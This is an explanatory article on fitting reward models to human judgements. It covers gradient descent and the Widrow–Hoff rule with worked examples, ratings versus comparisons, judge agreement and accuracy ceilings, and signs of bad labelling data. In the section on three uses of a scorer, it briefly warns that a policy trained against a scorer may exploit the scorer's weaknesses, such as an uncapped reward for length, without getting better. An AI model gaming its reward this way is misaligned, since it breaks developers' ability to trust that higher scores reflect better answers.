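# Fitting a scoring function to human judgements by gradient descent

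## What is fitted, to what data, and for what use

A scoring function, or scorer, takes an item, such as an essay, a photograph or a chatbot's answer, and returns one number meant to track how people would judge it. To fit the scorer, a computer adjusts the numbers inside it in many small steps, usually by gradient descent, so that its scores agree more and more closely with judgements people have supplied. Scorers of this kind play a large part in training AI assistants, where developers call them reward models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes them as "proxy objectives", meaning that they stand in for human approval, which nobody can write down as a formula.

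### An answer, a judge and a score

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Each person typed their own prompt, received up to four answers from different models, and rated each one by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the person never saw. One person asked whether the model knew who the South African president is, a prompt that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use as an illustration in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, who held the office, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

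The item here is the answer together with its prompt, since "Cyril Ramaphosa" is a good reply to this question but not to most others. The judge is the person who moves the slider. A rating is the number a judge gives to one item, and a comparison is a judge's choice of the better of two items. Ratings can be converted into comparisons by choosing the item with the higher number, but comparisons cannot be converted back into ratings because they do not show how much better the chosen item was.

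A simple scorer needs the item as a list of numbers, its features. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, computed twelve features for each of 29,347 PRISM answers, among them the logarithm of the word count, the amount of list and heading formatting, the number of refusal or disclaimer phrases, and the similarity in meaning between answer and prompt. A linear scorer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

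score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

The features x describe the item, and fitting changes only the scorer's weights w. In the regression that Chen and colleagues ran, the weights are in rating points per standard deviation, which is a typical amount by which answers to the same prompt differ on that feature. The weights were +5.56 for length, +3.69 for relevance to the prompt, +1.93 for lists and headings, −2.14 for refusal language, and almost nothing (0.05) for cautionary phrases. If one answer is a standard deviation longer than another and has a standard deviation more refusal language, but is otherwise alike, its score is 5.56 − 2.14 = 3.42 points higher.

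The twelve features do not directly measure whether an answer is correct. Replacing Ramaphosa's name with Zuma's in GPT-4's answer makes it wrong, but the word count, formatting, caveats and number of capitalised words (part of the feature meant to capture "factual and informative") stay the same. Ten of the twelve features keep their values, and the other two, which measure similarity in meaning, may shift a little. The score therefore hardly changes, and no choice of weights can fix this.

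Choosing among weights requires a measure, called the loss, of how badly the scores disagree with the judgements. A common loss for ratings is the squared error. If the score is 60 and the judge gave 72, the loss on that item is 12² = 144. The loss on a dataset is the average over its items.

### Gradient descent with one weight

In the simplest case, the scorer has one weight, w, and the data contain one item, whose only feature equals 1 and whose rating is 3. The score is w × 1 = w, and the loss is (w − 3)², so the best weight is 3. With twelve weights, or billions, nobody can read off the best values, but gradient descent needs only the slope of the loss at the current weights.

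The slope of (w − 3)² is 2(w − 3). Where it is negative, the loss falls as w grows, so w should go up; where it is positive, w should go down. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by an amount proportional to it:

new w = w − step size × 2(w − 3)

Start at w = 0 with a step size of 0.25.

| Step | w | Loss | Slope | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | −6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −3 | 2.25 |
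| 3 | 2.25 | 0.5625 | −1.5 | 2.625 |

Each step halves the distance to 3. In general, a step multiplies that distance by 1 − 2 × step size. With a step size of 0.5, the weight reaches 3 in one step. With a step size of 1, it alternates between 0 and 6 forever. With anything larger, it moves further from 3 at each step. For example, a step size of 1.25 takes it from 0 to 7.5 and then to −3.75. When there are many weights, the gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and each step updates all the weights at once.

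If we add a second item that also has feature value 1, and the two ratings are 2 and 4, the average loss is (w − 3)² + 1. Its slope is the same as before, so full-batch gradient descent, which averages the slopes of all the training examples before each step, still moves w from 0 to 1.5 to 2.25. But the loss can no longer reach zero, because any scorer must give two items with identical features the same score, and that score can't match both ratings.

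The alternative is to update the weight after each example. If the rating of 4 comes first and the two examples then alternate, the weight goes 0, 2, 2, 3, 2.5, so it gets close to 3 quickly, but it never settles and ends up moving back and forth between roughly 2.67 and 3.33. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal describe the same behaviour in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), though they draw the examples at random, whereas the calculation above alternates to keep the arithmetic short. Far from the minimum, every example moves the weight in the same direction, but near it the method enters a "region of confusion" where a step may well go in the wrong direction. Shrinking the step size as training goes on lets the weight settle. For a linear scorer with squared error, the one-example step is the Widrow–Hoff rule.

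People accept the noisier updates of single-example steps because each step takes much less computation. A full-batch step on the PRISM answers requires 29,347 gradients before any weight changes, while a single-example step requires one. If the training set were copied ten times over, the best weights would stay the same and each full-batch step would take ten times as much computation, but the single-example method would run exactly as before. Real datasets contain few exact copies but many near-repeats, so a full-batch step still does some redundant work. Developers who fit reward models usually compromise by averaging over a small random batch.

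### Training data and held-out data

The training data are the data used to set the weights, and a low loss on them is evidence about those items only. For example, a scorer could be a table that lists every training answer with its rating. If each answer has one rating, the table's training loss is exactly zero, but it cannot score an answer that it does not list.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives an example from arithmetic modulo 5, where counting returns to 0 after 4. If the training data are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2, a lookup table and the rule of addition both reproduce them with zero loss. The training loss therefore cannot distinguish the two, although only the rule gives 2 + 4 = 1.

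Held-out data are judgements kept out of the fitting and used only to check the fitted scorer. If the scorer is fixed before the check begins, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that its measured error rate on n independent held-out cases lies within √(ln(2/η) / (2n)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − η. With 1,000 held-out comparisons and η = 0.05, that is about 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee does not apply to the training data, because fitting chose the weights to do well there. It also does not hold if a team tries fifty scorers on the held-out set and keeps the best one, so the usual practice is to split the data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing among candidates, and a test set for checking the one finally chosen.

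Chen and colleagues split their data by person, so they tested the shared weights on people whose ratings had not been used to fit them. A linear scorer with nearly all of their features, plus terms for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen, ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs as the judge had, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is real but modest, and whether it is good enough depends on what the score is used for.

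### Three uses

One use is to rank existing items. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes several answers and the scorer picks the one to show. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists this procedure among their uses. Only the order of the scores matters here. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states formally that, for choosing among outputs, it is enough to learn the true quality up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change of scale that keeps the order, such as doubling or cubing every score.

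Predicting a judge's verdict requires more than ranking answers correctly. If the aim is to forecast ratings, a scorer that ranks every answer correctly but scores each one 20 points too high gets every rating wrong. If the aim is to forecast how often judges will prefer one answer to another, the difference between the two scores must also be the right size. The Bradley–Terry model converts this difference into a probability with the logistic function, so a difference of 0.1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 52% of the time, and a difference of 3 means that it wins about 95% of the time. Multiplying every score by 30 would therefore change the forecast from 52% to 95% without changing the ranking.

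In real data too, a scorer can get better at predicting ratings without getting better at ordering pairs. When Chen and colleagues gave each person their own weights, learned from that person's other conversations and pulled towards the shared weights, the squared error on held-out ratings fell by 2.1 squared rating points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.7). The share of pairs in the right order was essentially unchanged (−0.02 percentage points). When they fitted a linear scorer with the same inputs to pairs instead of ratings, that share rose by 0.35 percentage points. This small gain came entirely from choosing a loss closer to the intended use.

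The score can also serve as the target for training another system, the policy, to produce items that score higher. Ordering and calibration on a fixed set of answers are then no longer enough, because training pushes the policy towards new answers with high scores and, as Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the scorer without getting any better. For example, the linear scorer above adds 5.56 points for every further standard deviation of length, with no ceiling, although this number describes an association among the answers people happened to see and is no evidence that padding an answer would please them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a scorer that orders every pair correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. A less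 accurate scorer that separates those answers' scores more widely can get the policy to better answers sooner.

### Three questions about a fitted scorer

A fitted scorer can perform badly for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The fitting procedure may not reach the lowest loss. Even a scorer that reaches the lowest loss may not match what the judges think, because of the choice of loss or data. And a scorer that does match the judges on items like the training data may be wrong when it is later used on different ones.

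Gradient descent on (w − 3)² converges to the lowest loss from any starting point, for any positive step size below 1, because the loss has a single valley. A deep network's loss surface is more complicated, and Zhao notes that the solution reached there may depend strongly on the starting weights, the step size and the noise in the steps. Reaching the lowest loss means only that the optimisation succeeded, and the fitted function may still score poorly in use, as the lookup table shows.

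Even when an optimiser reaches the lowest loss, whether the scorer recovers what judges think depends on the data and the form of the scorer. In the example with ratings of 2 and 4, the lowest loss gives both items a score of 3, which is the average but matches neither rating. Chen and colleagues found that all twelve features, together with the model and the screen position, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings among answers to the same prompt. The rest must come from qualities that the features miss, differences between people, and inconsistency. Comparisons can also form a cycle, as when a majority of judges prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no scorer that gives each answer a single number can reproduce it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scorer depends on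 which answers were compared. Two teams could therefore question the same judges about different samples of answers, both reach the lowest loss, and end up with different scorers.

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they don't show how well a scorer handles unfamiliar items. PRISM allows a small test of this because, after the opening turn, participants rated pairs of answers that both came from the same model. Chen and colleagues applied the weights from the opening turn to 17,908 such pairs and predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of them, against 65.8% for held-out pairs from the opening turn. The comparison is imperfect because two answers from one model resemble each other more, which makes the task harder for any scorer, and because knowing which model wrote each answer helped produce the 65.8%. Still, these were the same people in the same conversations,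 a turn or two later. Kirk and colleagues had also instructed the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so the weight on length comes from short answers, and the data contain almost nothing about how people would rate a reply of two thousand words. A policy in training can begin to produce answers unlike those in the data without being instructed to, so Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead once the policy's own answers differ substantially from the benchmark's.

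## Collecting the judgements

PRISM's participants gave every answer a number. Most teams that fit reward models ask for comparisons instead, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps any ratings as extra data. The choice matters because each format leaves out some information, which fitting cannot restore.

### What each format records

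A rating shows whether an item is good, not only whether it is better than another. But judges use the same scale differently. One judge might rate two answers 40 and 60, while another rates them 85 and 90. They agree on the order, but the second judge gave the worse answer a higher rating than the first gave the better one. If different judges see different answers, some of the variation in the ratings comes from which judge rated which answer.

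Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw large differences of this kind in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, where 15 specialists rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Part of the spread may come from the paintings, since the specialists were split into three panels of five and each panel rated a different category.

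Comparisons avoid the problem because stretching or shifting a judge's private scale does not change which item they prefer. Comparisons do not record how strong each preference is, though the Bradley–Terry model recovers some of this information from how often one item beats another.

Some teams ask judges directly how strongly they prefer one answer. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offered judges six options for each of 40,476 comparisons, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". This reintroduces differences in how judges use the scale. Judges from one labelling company tended to call an answer "better", while judges from another more often chose "slightly better". The second company handled only the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier, so habit is not the only possible explanation.

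A judge who ranks k items supplies k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or six for four items. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts to read three research reports on the same question and award gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes at about $31 an hour, so each of its three comparisons cost roughly $8. The three comparisons are worth less than three made separately, because misreading one report affects two of them. A judge who picks only the best of several items, as is common for generated images, gives no order among the rest.

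A "tie" option lets a judge record indifference in a single label. Without it, indifferent judges have to pick one of the two items, and their indifference shows up only when many such picks split evenly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) left ties out so that judges would look harder for small differences. Judges also differ in how readily they call a tie. Among the painting specialists, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who used more ties agreed less with the rest of their panel.

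### The same items, rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and separately compare pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. They then converted the ratings into comparisons. The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of the 500 pairs. In 14.2%, the ratings favoured one answer and the direct comparison favoured the other. In the remaining 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

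Switching between ratings and comparisons changed the verdicts about as much as switching judges did. Ratings and comparisons agreed with each other 63% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of the two verdicts was "equal". By the same rule, a fourth judge agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time within the comparison format.

A scorer can look better when it is tested with the same kind of judgement, ratings or comparisons, that it was fitted to. Bansal and colleagues fitted one scorer to ratings and another to comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the scorer fitted to comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the scorer fitted to ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the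 comparison scorer and 5 for the ratings scorer.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, judges rated both answers from 1 to 5 and then compared them in the same sitting. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference, though judges may have made their comparisons fit the ratings they had just given. Even so, the five-point scale was too coarse to record every difference, since judges showed a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had equal helpfulness ratings.

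Zhao and colleagues ran the most closely matched study. Each panel of five specialists rated 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, then rested for two days and compared pairs of the same paintings. While rating, they could look at reference paintings that illustrated each score. Kendall's W is 1 when all judges produce the same ranking and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It averaged 0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for comparisons.

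Part of this gap could come from the amount of data, since each specialist gave a painting one rating per quality but compared it with about 24 others. A fairer check converts the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs. All five specialists agreed on 28.7% of pairs by this method, against 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. Ties may explain some of the remaining difference, since two paintings can easily get the same rating on a five-point scale.

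The 15 specialists spent about 108 hours comparing answers and only about 7 hours rating them. One specialist's comparisons took about 7.2 hours on average and produced rankings that correlated at 0.860 with those from the full panel's comparisons. Three specialists' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total on average, and their rankings correlated at 0.910 with those from the full panel's ratings. The two correlations use different reference rankings, but the ratings did well per hour of work. The case for comparisons is stronger when each prompt has only two answers, because the judge must read both in either format and comparing them takes a single verdict.

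### How often judges agree

In 2022, the people OpenAI hired to label answers for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). When chance agreement is 50%, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

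Agreement on harder tasks has been similar or lower. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts from the relevant occupation averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed 71% of the time. Hwang and colleagues measured 55% agreement on research reports, where the option to call a tie lowers chance agreement, and list three similar benchmarks with figures between 68% and 84%. Even after several rounds of calibration, experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) who scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that two graders' scores on business case questions fell within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time.

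Raters almost always agree when the question is factual. In *MKA* (2026), they gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time on criteria such as whether a computed value was within tolerance.

Agreement also depends on which pairs the judges see. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight judges were often unanimous or nearly so because many captions differed greatly in quality. By contrast, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou et al., 2026) kept only the two best reports for each question, and its experts agreed 71.4% of the time.

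Some published agreement figures are calculated after filtering. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a raw kappa of 0.489, weighted so that large disagreements count more. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs with no overall winner. The 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* was also calculated after similar filtering. Discarding labels that disagree would raise kappa even if the judges answered at random, so the raw figure better measures how well they agreed.

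### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement among judges limits how accurate even a perfect scorer can appear. Suppose every pair has a right answer, each judge finds it with probability a, and judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 73% agreement means

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

and a is about 0.84. A perfect scorer would match a single judge's label 84% of the time. This is higher than the 73% agreement between two judges because the scorer adds no errors of its own.

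This calculation gives every pair the same error rate. At the other extreme, all judges might agree on 46% of the pairs and toss a coin on the remaining 54%. Agreement is again 46 + 27 = 73%, but no scorer could match more than 73% of the labels. For a two-way choice, any mixture of clear and doubtful pairs gives a maximum between these extremes. Majority votes raise the upper end of this range, because a vote of three independent judges is right more often than one judge.

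| Agreement between two judges | Ceiling against one judge's label | Ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% | 60–81% |
| 73% | 73–84% | 73–93% |
| 84% | 84–91% | 84–98% |

Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% agreement as an upper bound for models. That would be correct only if the experts either all agreed on a pair or labelled it at random. With equal error rates, a model could score up to 83% against one expert's label and about 92% against the majority votes that they used.

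Shared mistakes break the calculation. If every judge overlooks the same false claim, they agree perfectly and are all wrong.

If judges disagree because they value different things, there is no single right answer, so a also loses its meaning. The ranges in the table still apply to a scorer that ignores who is judging, but a scorer that took the judge into account could exceed them. Extra labels would measure how many people hold each view, and a majority vote would discard the minority view.

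Asking judges about the same item again can help to separate random error from lasting differences between judges. If all disagreement were random error, two judges would agree with each other about as often as one judge agrees with their own earlier verdict. The painting specialists repeated their earlier verdict on 78.3% to 93.3% of repeated pairs, but their panels' vote splits imply that two specialists agreed on at most about 70% of pairs. Some of their disagreement therefore seems to be lasting, although they may have remembered some of their first verdicts, which would have made them more likely to repeat them.

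Judges contradict themselves in some data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a judge who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It attributes 57% of inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges to content that gave people no basis for a stable preference, and 32% to cases where reasonable standards conflicted, such as a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model.

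### Choosing items and pairs

The items should cover the range of cases the scorer will be used on, and they should vary in ways that separate one quality from another. If every correct answer in the data is also long, collecting more labels on that data can't show whether judges care about correctness or length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* sampled general prompts by topic and complexity and drew the two answers in each pair from different models in a pool of 17.

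Close pairs carry more information about the score gap than lopsided ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better item wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 when p is 95%, about a fifth as much. Lv and colleagues kept close pairs for a similar reason, since comparing a strong report with an obviously weak one gives little help in learning fine distinctions. But near-ties produce the noisiest labels, and a scorer fitted only to good answers may be inaccurate on terrible ones.

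Judges usually compare answers to the same prompt, partly because it is hard to compare answers to different tasks, such as a poem and a tax calculation. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If a scorer adds 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt, its predictions for pairs within that prompt don't change. The scorer can still pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but its scores can't be used to tell which prompts a system handles well. Ratings can supply the common scale. Zhao and colleagues chose a few paintings whose ratings the specialists closely agreed on, used them as fixed points, and ordered the rest by comparisons.

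A team rarely needs to compare every possible pair. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, and each panel compared 612 of them. In a trial with a vision-language model in place of the specialists, rankings from 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with rankings from all 1,225. But the chosen pairs must connect all the items. If the paintings fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, the comparisons alone cannot rank one group against the other.

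In active selection, the current scorer helps choose which pairs to label next. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes methods that pick the pairs with the greatest expected information gain or the most uncertain outcome. Such methods can reduce the number of labels needed, but they tend to pass over pairs that the scorer gets wrong with high confidence. A random sample held out for testing can catch these errors, and it gives a fairer estimate of accuracy than pairs chosen for their difficulty.

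### One label or several

With a fixed number of labels and no extra cost for new items, it is usually better to label more items once each. Suppose a team estimates the average rating of a model's answers from m items with k labels each. Let V be the variance in quality between items and J the variance between judges on the same item. The variance of the estimate is

(V + J/k) / m

With 3,000 labels in total and k labels per item, the number of items m is 3,000/k and the variance becomes (kV + J)/3,000, which is smallest when k = 1. A second label on the same item helps average out only the judges' noise, while a label on a new item also helps average out differences between items. The same pattern holds for the weights of a linear scorer, where V is the variance in quality that the features don't explain.

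The best number of labels per item, k, changes if new items are expensive. If preparing an item costs c times as much as one label, the best k is √(cJ/V). For example, when V = J and c = 4, each item should get two labels.

Test items benefit more from several labels than training items do. If judges are right 84% of the time, two scorers whose true accuracies differ by 10 points will differ by only 6.8 points when measured against single labels, and by 8.6 points when measured against the majority of three labels. Some items also need repeated labels so that the team can measure agreement between judges.

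### Signs of bad data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, judges preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. With thousands of pairs, the difference is too large to be chance. Judges may favour the answer they read last, or stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. The helpfulness ratings also favoured the second answer, which fits the second explanation, but judges saw both answers while rating, so the order could have affected the ratings too. Placing answers at random, as *PlaylistEval* (2026) did, prevents stronger models from being placed second more often and keeps any preference for a position from favouring one model.

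Judges interviewed for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) said they sometimes skimmed long responses and relied on shortcuts. Their agreement was 94% on the original prompts and 40% on longer, personalised ones, though the second figure comes from only 24 items. *PlaylistEval* made 10% of its questions trivially easy and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed one. Zhao and colleagues required at least 10 seconds' viewing per pair and checked each specialist's preferences for cycles, which appeared in at most 4.47% of triples. A judge who decides quickly and consistently picks the longer answer can still pass both of these checks.

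Instructions also change during the work. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer discards much of the first batches because it is still narrowing its goals and methods. If a team pools labels from before and after such a change, it fits one scorer to answers to two different questions. The team can detect the shift by including some of the same pairs in early and late batches and recording which version of the instructions each judge followed.

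## Fitting ratings with a linear unit and squared error

The simplest way to fit a scorer to ratings is to make it linear and reduce its squared error by gradient descent. Theorists understand this case better than any other. They can predict which step sizes let gradient descent converge, where it converges and how long it takes, each under conditions that a team can check.

### The Widrow–Hoff rule

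Let y be the judge's rating of an item, and write w·x for the item's score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . The loss on the item is half the squared error:

½(y − w·x)²

The half has no effect on which weights are best and only tidies the algebra. Raising w₁ by a tiny amount raises the score by x₁ times that amount, so the slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is −(y − w·x)x₁. The other weights follow the same pattern. Moving every weight against its slope gives

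w ← w + η(y − w·x)x

where η (eta) is the step size. Each weight changes by the step size times the error times that weight's feature. If the score is too low, the weights on positive features go up. A feature that equals zero leaves its weight alone.

Widrow and Hoff derived the rule from the squared error in this way in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960). They pointed out that an operator can get the slopes from the error and the inputs alone, without squaring, averaging or differentiating. Engineers call this the LMS rule, for "least mean squares".

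The two engineers also built a machine that used it, ADALINE (for "adaptive linear"), which was about the size of a lunch pail. An operator entered a crude pattern on a 4 × 4 grid of switches, each counting as +1 or −1. The machine multiplied each of the 16 inputs by a weight set with an adjustable resistor, added the products and a constant level, and showed the total on a meter. After each pattern, the operator read the error and changed all 17 settings by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error. Each change removed 1/17 of the error, so the last one brought it to zero. This procedure is the LMS rule with a step size of 1/17.

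In one experiment, the operator trained ADALINE to give a meter reading of +60 for a T, 0 for a G and −60 for an F. If these targets had been a judge's ratings, ADALINE would have been the kind of scorer this section describes.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a linear unit from the same period, also adds up weighted inputs, but its rule measures the error after a threshold has turned the total into a yes or a no, so its weights change only when that answer is wrong. ADALINE's operator read the error before the threshold, so the weights could change even when the answer was right. The lecture slides *Adalines* give an example with a target of +1 and a total of 0.3. The threshold correctly turns this total into a yes, but the error is still 0.7, so the LMS rule raises the total.

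This behaviour is right for ratings, since a score of 3 is wrong if the judge gave a 5, but it suits yes-or-no labels less well. If the target for "yes" is +1 and the total is 3, the verdict is correct, yet the LMS rule treats the extra 2 as an error and pulls the total down. The logistic loss, which developers use for comparisons, doesn't have this problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge rates three chatbot answers. Each answer has two features. The first is 1 if the answer addresses the question, and the second is 1 if it names a source. The linear unit has no constant term.

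| Answer | Features | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question, no source | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Names a source, misses the question | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Does both | (1, 1) | 5 |

The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

½[(3 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + (5 − w₁ − w₂)²]

Both slopes are zero at the lowest point, so 2w₁ + w₂ = 8 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 6, which gives w₁ = 10/3 and w₂ = 4/3. The three scores are 3.33, 1.33 and 4.67, each a third of a point from its rating. No weights can remove all three errors, because the third score is always the sum of the first two, but the judge rated the answers 3, 1 and 5.

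Full-batch gradient descent adds up the LMS rule's changes for the three items and applies them in one step. When the weights start at zero, the errors are 3, 1 and 5. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × (3 + 5) = 4 and the second by 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3.

| Step | Weights | Errors | Loss | Next weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 3, 1, 5 | 17.5 | (4, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | −1, −2, −2 | 4.5 | (2.5, 1) |
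| 3 | (2.5, 1) | 0.5, 0, 1.5 | 1.25 | (3.5, 1.75) |
| 4 | (3.5, 1.75) | −0.5, −0.75, −0.25 | 0.44 | (3.125, 1.25) |

The weights overshoot, come back too far, and gradually converge to (3.33, 1.33). The pattern is clearer in their sum and difference. The sum goes 0, 7, 3.5, 5.25, 4.375 and converges to 4.67. The difference goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and converges to 2. Each step multiplies the sum's distance from its final value by 1 − 3η, and the difference's distance by 1 − η.

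The numbers 3 and 1 in these factors are the curvatures of the loss, which measure how sharply it bends in each of two directions. They are the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives. The curvature is 3 when both weights rise by the same amount, because all three scores then change, the third by twice as much as the others. It is 1 when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, because the third score then does not change.

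### Where gradient descent ends up

With a linear scorer and squared error, the loss is convex for any items and ratings, meaning that a straight line between two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface. Each item's squared error is a parabola in the weights, flat in the directions that leave that item's score unchanged, and a sum of such shapes is either a bowl or a trough with a flat bottom. The loss is therefore at its lowest wherever its slope is zero, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one.

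Convexity requires the score to be linear in the weights, but the features can be anything, including the logarithm of a word count or the product of two other features. A deep network's score is not linear in its weights.

A convex loss can have several sets of weights that reach its minimum. The best weights are unique if no feature is a linear combination of the others across the training items. Suppose the team in the example adds a third feature, the number of good points, which is always the sum of the first two. Then the weights (10/3 − t, 4/3 − t, t) give the same three scores for every t, so the ratings don't determine t. The best weights are also not unique whenever there are more features than items.

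When many sets of weights fit the ratings equally well, the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. *Adalines* gives an example with two items and three features. The items are (−1, 1, −1) with target −1 and (1, 1, −1) with target 1, and any weights of the form (1, t, t) fit both exactly. In both items the third feature is the negative of the second, so every LMS step moves the second and third weights by equal and opposite amounts. If both start at zero, their sum stays at zero, and the only exact fit with that property is (1, 0, 0).

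This is also the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). For squared error, gradient descent from zero always ends at the smallest-norm solution if the step size is small enough to converge. If the weights start at (0, 5, 5) instead, they end at (1, 5, 5). Both solutions fit the two training items perfectly, but for a new item with features (0, 1, 1), the first gives a score of 0 and the second gives 10, and the ratings provide no reason to prefer either score. Starting at zero amounts to assuming that a combination of features that the training items don't test adds nothing to the score.

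### Step size and speed

Full-batch gradient descent converges from any starting point if the step size is positive and below 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the worked example, the limit is 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the sum of the weights alternates between 0 and 9.33 forever. At 0.7, each step multiplies the sum's distance from the optimum of 4.67 by −1.1, so the distance is more than ten times as large after 25 steps. The difference of the weights still converges quickly, since its factor is 0.3, but the fit is useless because the sum diverges.

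The limit on the step size depends on how one writes the loss. If the loss is the average over the three items instead of the sum, the curvatures are a third as large and the limit rises to 2. *Adalines* gives the limit as 1 divided by the largest curvature because its update rule has an extra factor of 2. Gradient descent can therefore diverge when a step size is copied from one program to another, even if the data are the same.

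The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, κ (kappa), determines how fast gradient descent converges. A step size small enough for the sharpest direction makes slow progress in the flattest one. The best constant step size multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step. In the example, κ is 3, so the best step size, 0.5, halves the distance every time. With κ = 100, reducing the distance tenfold can take about 115 steps.

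A change of units alone can cause this. Suppose the team records the first feature as 10 instead of 1. The best first weight becomes a tenth as large and all the scores stay the same, but the curvatures become about 200.5 and 1.5. The step size must then stay below 0.01, and a tenfold reduction in distance can take about 154 steps instead of three or four. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation prevents this.

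Standardising features doesn't help when two of them nearly duplicate each other, such as word count and character count. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.98, the ratio of curvatures is 99. Gradient descent quickly finds the right total for the two weights but takes much longer to divide it between them. The division often matters little for prediction, because the scores of items like the training data depend mainly on the total.

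These limits apply to full-batch steps. If each step uses a single item and the step size is constant, the weights never settle, as with the ratings of 2 and 4 earlier, because each item still has an error of a third of a point at the best weights. With a step size of 0.5 and the items always in the same order, the weights end up cycling through (3.5, 1.5), (3.25, 1.5) and (3.25, 1.25). The best weights, (3.33, 1.33), lie on the line from the last point back to the first, but the step between those points goes past them. With a step size of 0.05, each weight in the cycle stays within about 0.012 of its best value.

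Widrow and Hoff called this extra error "misadjustment" and measured it as a fraction of the lowest possible mean squared error. Their approximate formula gives 50% when the operator cancels the whole error on every pattern. Cancelling half the error each time would halve the misadjustment but double the time needed to adapt. The movement dies out if the step size shrinks towards zero slowly enough, or if some set of weights fits every item exactly, so that no errors are left to cause it.

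### What the fitted weights mean

Judges often give the same item different ratings. Let m(x) be the average rating of items with features x. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

average of (y − w·x)² = average of (y − m(x))² + average of (m(x) − w·x)²

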